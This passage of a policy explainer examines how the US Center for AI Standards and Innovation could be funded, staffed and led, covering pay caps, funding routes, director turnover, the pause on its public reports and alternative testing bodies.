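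Obernolte said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", but he hoped to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. He also offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and acknowledged that the right number was not clear either. Staff account for most of the cost in both IFP's estimate and that of Egan and colleagues, so Congress can hardly settle the budget without some idea of how many people the centre needs.

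## Whether money is the main constraint

Even with $84 million a year, CAISI would have to hire well over 100 people who could earn much more at AI companies. It would also need a permanent director, which it has lacked since July 2026, and permission to publish its findings. Some critics therefore want to change how the centre hires, whom it answers to or who does the testing, and they usually want to give it more money too.

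### Pay and hiring

New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. At the 2025 cap, those multiples are about $390,000 and almost $1 million. Many researchers also hold shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

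FAS wants the Commerce Department to avoid these limits by sponsoring a federally funded research and development centre, the National AI Laboratory. An agency pays for such a centre and sets its objectives, while an outside organisation, such as a university or a non-profit, runs it and employs the staff. Because the staff are not civil servants, the operator can hire faster and pay more. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, works this way. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, and the laboratory built and operates Perseverance.

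FAS says a prototype laboratory with a few dozen people might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It gives no estimate for the full version but points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for salaries and everything else, roughly half of what IFP assumes for a CAISI employee on federal pay. A laboratory meant to compete with AI companies for staff would cost far more per person.

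It would also take a long time to set up. Commerce would have to show that no existing institution could do the work, publish at least three notices over 90 days and go through a White House review. Its one existing centre of this kind, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from first notice to contract. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that some centres elsewhere have drifted beyond their original mission, and that critics complained of micromanagement when the Department of Energy tightened its oversight of its laboratories.

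The laboratory would not replace CAISI either. Federal rules require the sponsoring agency to have enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work. FAS expects CAISI to provide that expertise, so Congress would have to fund both CAISI and the laboratory.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also linked hiring to money. He was the witness at a House Science Committee hearing on 22 July 2026 (House Science Committee Democrats, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026). Kratsios said that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring in talented people for "tours of duty",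 which he said "does require resources". He didn't say how much money CAISI needs, though Obernolte repeated his own figure of about $100 million a year.

CAISI's size suggests that money is the tighter limit for now. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, puts its full-time staff at only 20 to 30. That is about as many as CAISI can afford at IFP's rates. It has also found good people on federal pay. Most of its staff are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning experts, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. But finding 150 people willing to take a large pay cut would be much harder than finding a few dozen.

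The government already has some ways to make hiring easier. Mahmood points out that agencies can skip most of the usual hiring procedure for technical AI posts until 2028, and can offer bonuses that bring an employee's total pay to $250,600. The Office of Personnel Management can allow even more for posts it considers critical. The office also runs the US Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years, much like the tours of duty that Kratsios described. The programme has 1,000 places and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Mahmood wants CAISI to have preferential access to these fellows. But the host agency pays each fellow's salary, so CAISI could not take many on its current budget.

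### Other sources of money

IFP suggests several ways to fund CAISI besides a larger appropriation. One is a NIST foundation, a non-profit that the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create. Companies and philanthropies could donate to it, and it could pay for fellowships and joint projects with industry. Four former NIST directors, the Semiconductor Industry Association and IFP supported the 2024 version of the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Fischer unveil bipartisan bill to establish NIST nonprofit foundation*. The House Science Committee passed it unanimously, but it did not become law. Its sponsors have since reintroduced it in both chambers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*.

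Even the foundation's supporters do not expect it to pay for CAISI's core work. IFP says CAISI would still need appropriations for that, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks a foundation could not provide large numbers of technical staff for years at a time. AI companies might also donate to the foundation. CAISI would then be testing the products of companies that help fund it, and people would have reason to doubt a favourable result.

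NIST could instead move money from its other laboratories. IFP puts the STRS account at about $1.1 billion and says roughly 70 percent of it is flexible, which would be about $770 million. Raising CAISI from $10 million to $84 million would take almost a tenth of that. IFP suggests starting with the Information Technology Laboratory's AI work, which overlaps with CAISI's. But NIST has only $56 million for all its AI work in FY2026. Giving all of it to CAISI would still leave CAISI well short of $84 million, and NIST would have nothing left for the AI tasks that the plan gives to its other staff. IFP does not explain how a large transfer would fit with the ceiling Congress set for CAISI.

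The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments. The money could pay for computers or a simulated network for testing cyberattacks. IFP also suggests using it to cover a gap until Congress provides more. Using it to pay permanent staff would be risky, since Commerce might spend the next year's money on something else.

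CAISI could also charge other federal agencies for its work under the Economy Act. The intelligence agencies, for example, could buy evaluations. Mahmood reports that CAISI already gets more requests from other agencies than it can easily handle, so there is some demand. But the agencies that paid would choose the tests, and the same small staff would have to run them alongside the work in the Action Plan. Other agencies can also lend staff, sometimes at no charge. IFP calls these arrangements "piecemeal" and says they could not fund even its limited, $26 million version of CAISI.

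### Lost directors and unpublished reports

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. But Commerce told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to go in another direction. It chose Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still onboarding.

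Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI. He was still doing both jobs in November, ABC News reported. A larger budget would not solve this problem, and an acting director who also runs the whole of NIST is badly placed to expand the centre to several times its present size. However, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still evaluating frontier models.

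By then CAISI had orders to stop reporting the results in public. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed public report on such a model could show attackers what it does best.

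Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He accepted that advanced models raise security concerns but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His request would let CAISI withhold dangerous details and publish the rest, as it had done before June.

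The halt could keep CAISI from publishing the evaluations of Chinese models for Communist Party bias that the Action Plan calls for, whatever the centre's budget. It may have exceptions, however, since NIST lists CAISI items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out after the order to stop. The halt could also make hiring harder, because CAISI cannot match industry pay and needs other ways to attract researchers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many leading researchers have looked for university posts at far lower salaries because they wanted more freedom in their research, and it lists the ability to publish among the attractions of its proposed laboratory.

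### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary of an article in The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported.

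Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's judgements, or soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages an AI programme at FAS, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public interest. Others expect the move to bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

There is good evidence that CAISI needed more influence. In 2026 the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a peripheral role in these decisions. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before the government blocked it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended on people with access to the president, such as Treasury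 Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. No one in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's results.

The critics also have a strong case, because Cairncross, who would oversee the officials, helped to stop the public reports. The most likely result may be that CAISI's findings matter more inside the government while outsiders see less of them. That would help the plan's national security work but not the parts meant for industry and the public. More funding is less certain. Kratsios supports it, but Congress decides, and its members began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

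### A narrower role, or other testers

AFPI's paper appeared on 31 March, before these disputes became public. AFPI is close to the administration, and Mahmood blames Biden-era diversity policies for some of the government's difficulties in hiring. Yet Mahmood calls CAISI "chronically underfunded" and wants Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year, a range that includes IFP's estimate. The paper does not estimate the cost of the work in detail and relies partly on comparisons with similar institutes abroad. Singapore's has $39 million in committed funding and Britain's has over $330 million, but these totals cover several years, so they are a weak guide to how much CAISI needs each year.

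Mahmood thinks money is only half of the problem, because CAISI has many missions and no clear focus. The paper proposes four roles for CAISI: giving other agencies technical help, connecting industry with the government, analysing competition with China and other rivals, and developing standards. Congress would write these roles into law and bar the centre from diversity work, so that a later administration could not redirect it. This would make CAISI's mission clearer but not much smaller, because the four roles cover most of what it does now and Mahmood adds new duties, such as collecting confidential reports from AI companies on where the technology is heading and issuing a quarterly report on international competition.

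The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposed a larger change in its March 2025 advice on the Action Plan. Writing for the center, Omaar (2025) recommended keeping the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, but focusing it on how AI systems perform after release. Omaar argued that tests before release give lawmakers too little information, because the risks depend on how people use a system as well as how developers build it. Omaar also wanted national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and free testing tools that anyone could use. The argument for focusing on performance after release is a good one for faulty medical or insurance software, where evidence builds up from many cases. It works less well for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a single incident could be a catastrophe. Omaar gave no budget for the institute, and the databases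 would also need staff.

Other parts of the government could also do more of the testing. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA has more experience of such attacks than CAISI and can use secret intelligence to design the tests. Gizmodo reported that some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, which would make use of CAISI's relationships with AI companies. The order could relieve CAISI of some cybersecurity work, but it does not cover standards, Chinese propaganda or biological risks.

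Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, Defense or State, according to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy also has supercomputers and experience in national security. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House Science Committee's bill to put CAISI into law, would order a study of moving it out of NIST but keeping it within Commerce. A move would not reduce the number of people the centre needs.

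The administration has shown more interest in letting companies check themselves. In October it launched a Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out a voluntary agreement with six leading developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may allow industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards. This would cost taxpayers little because developers already have the models, computers and specialists. But developers also have a commercial interest in the results. According to ABC News, the administration had not said by November how it would check their compliance with the agreement.

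Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act would require each leading developer to hire a licensed private auditor, though developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and would give it the additional job of licensing and overseeing the auditors.

None of these proposals calls for cutting CAISI's budget or keeping it at $10 million. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0, according to the committee's Republicans. Transformer reported that the bill's limit of $20 million a year came from a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that sum to let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".
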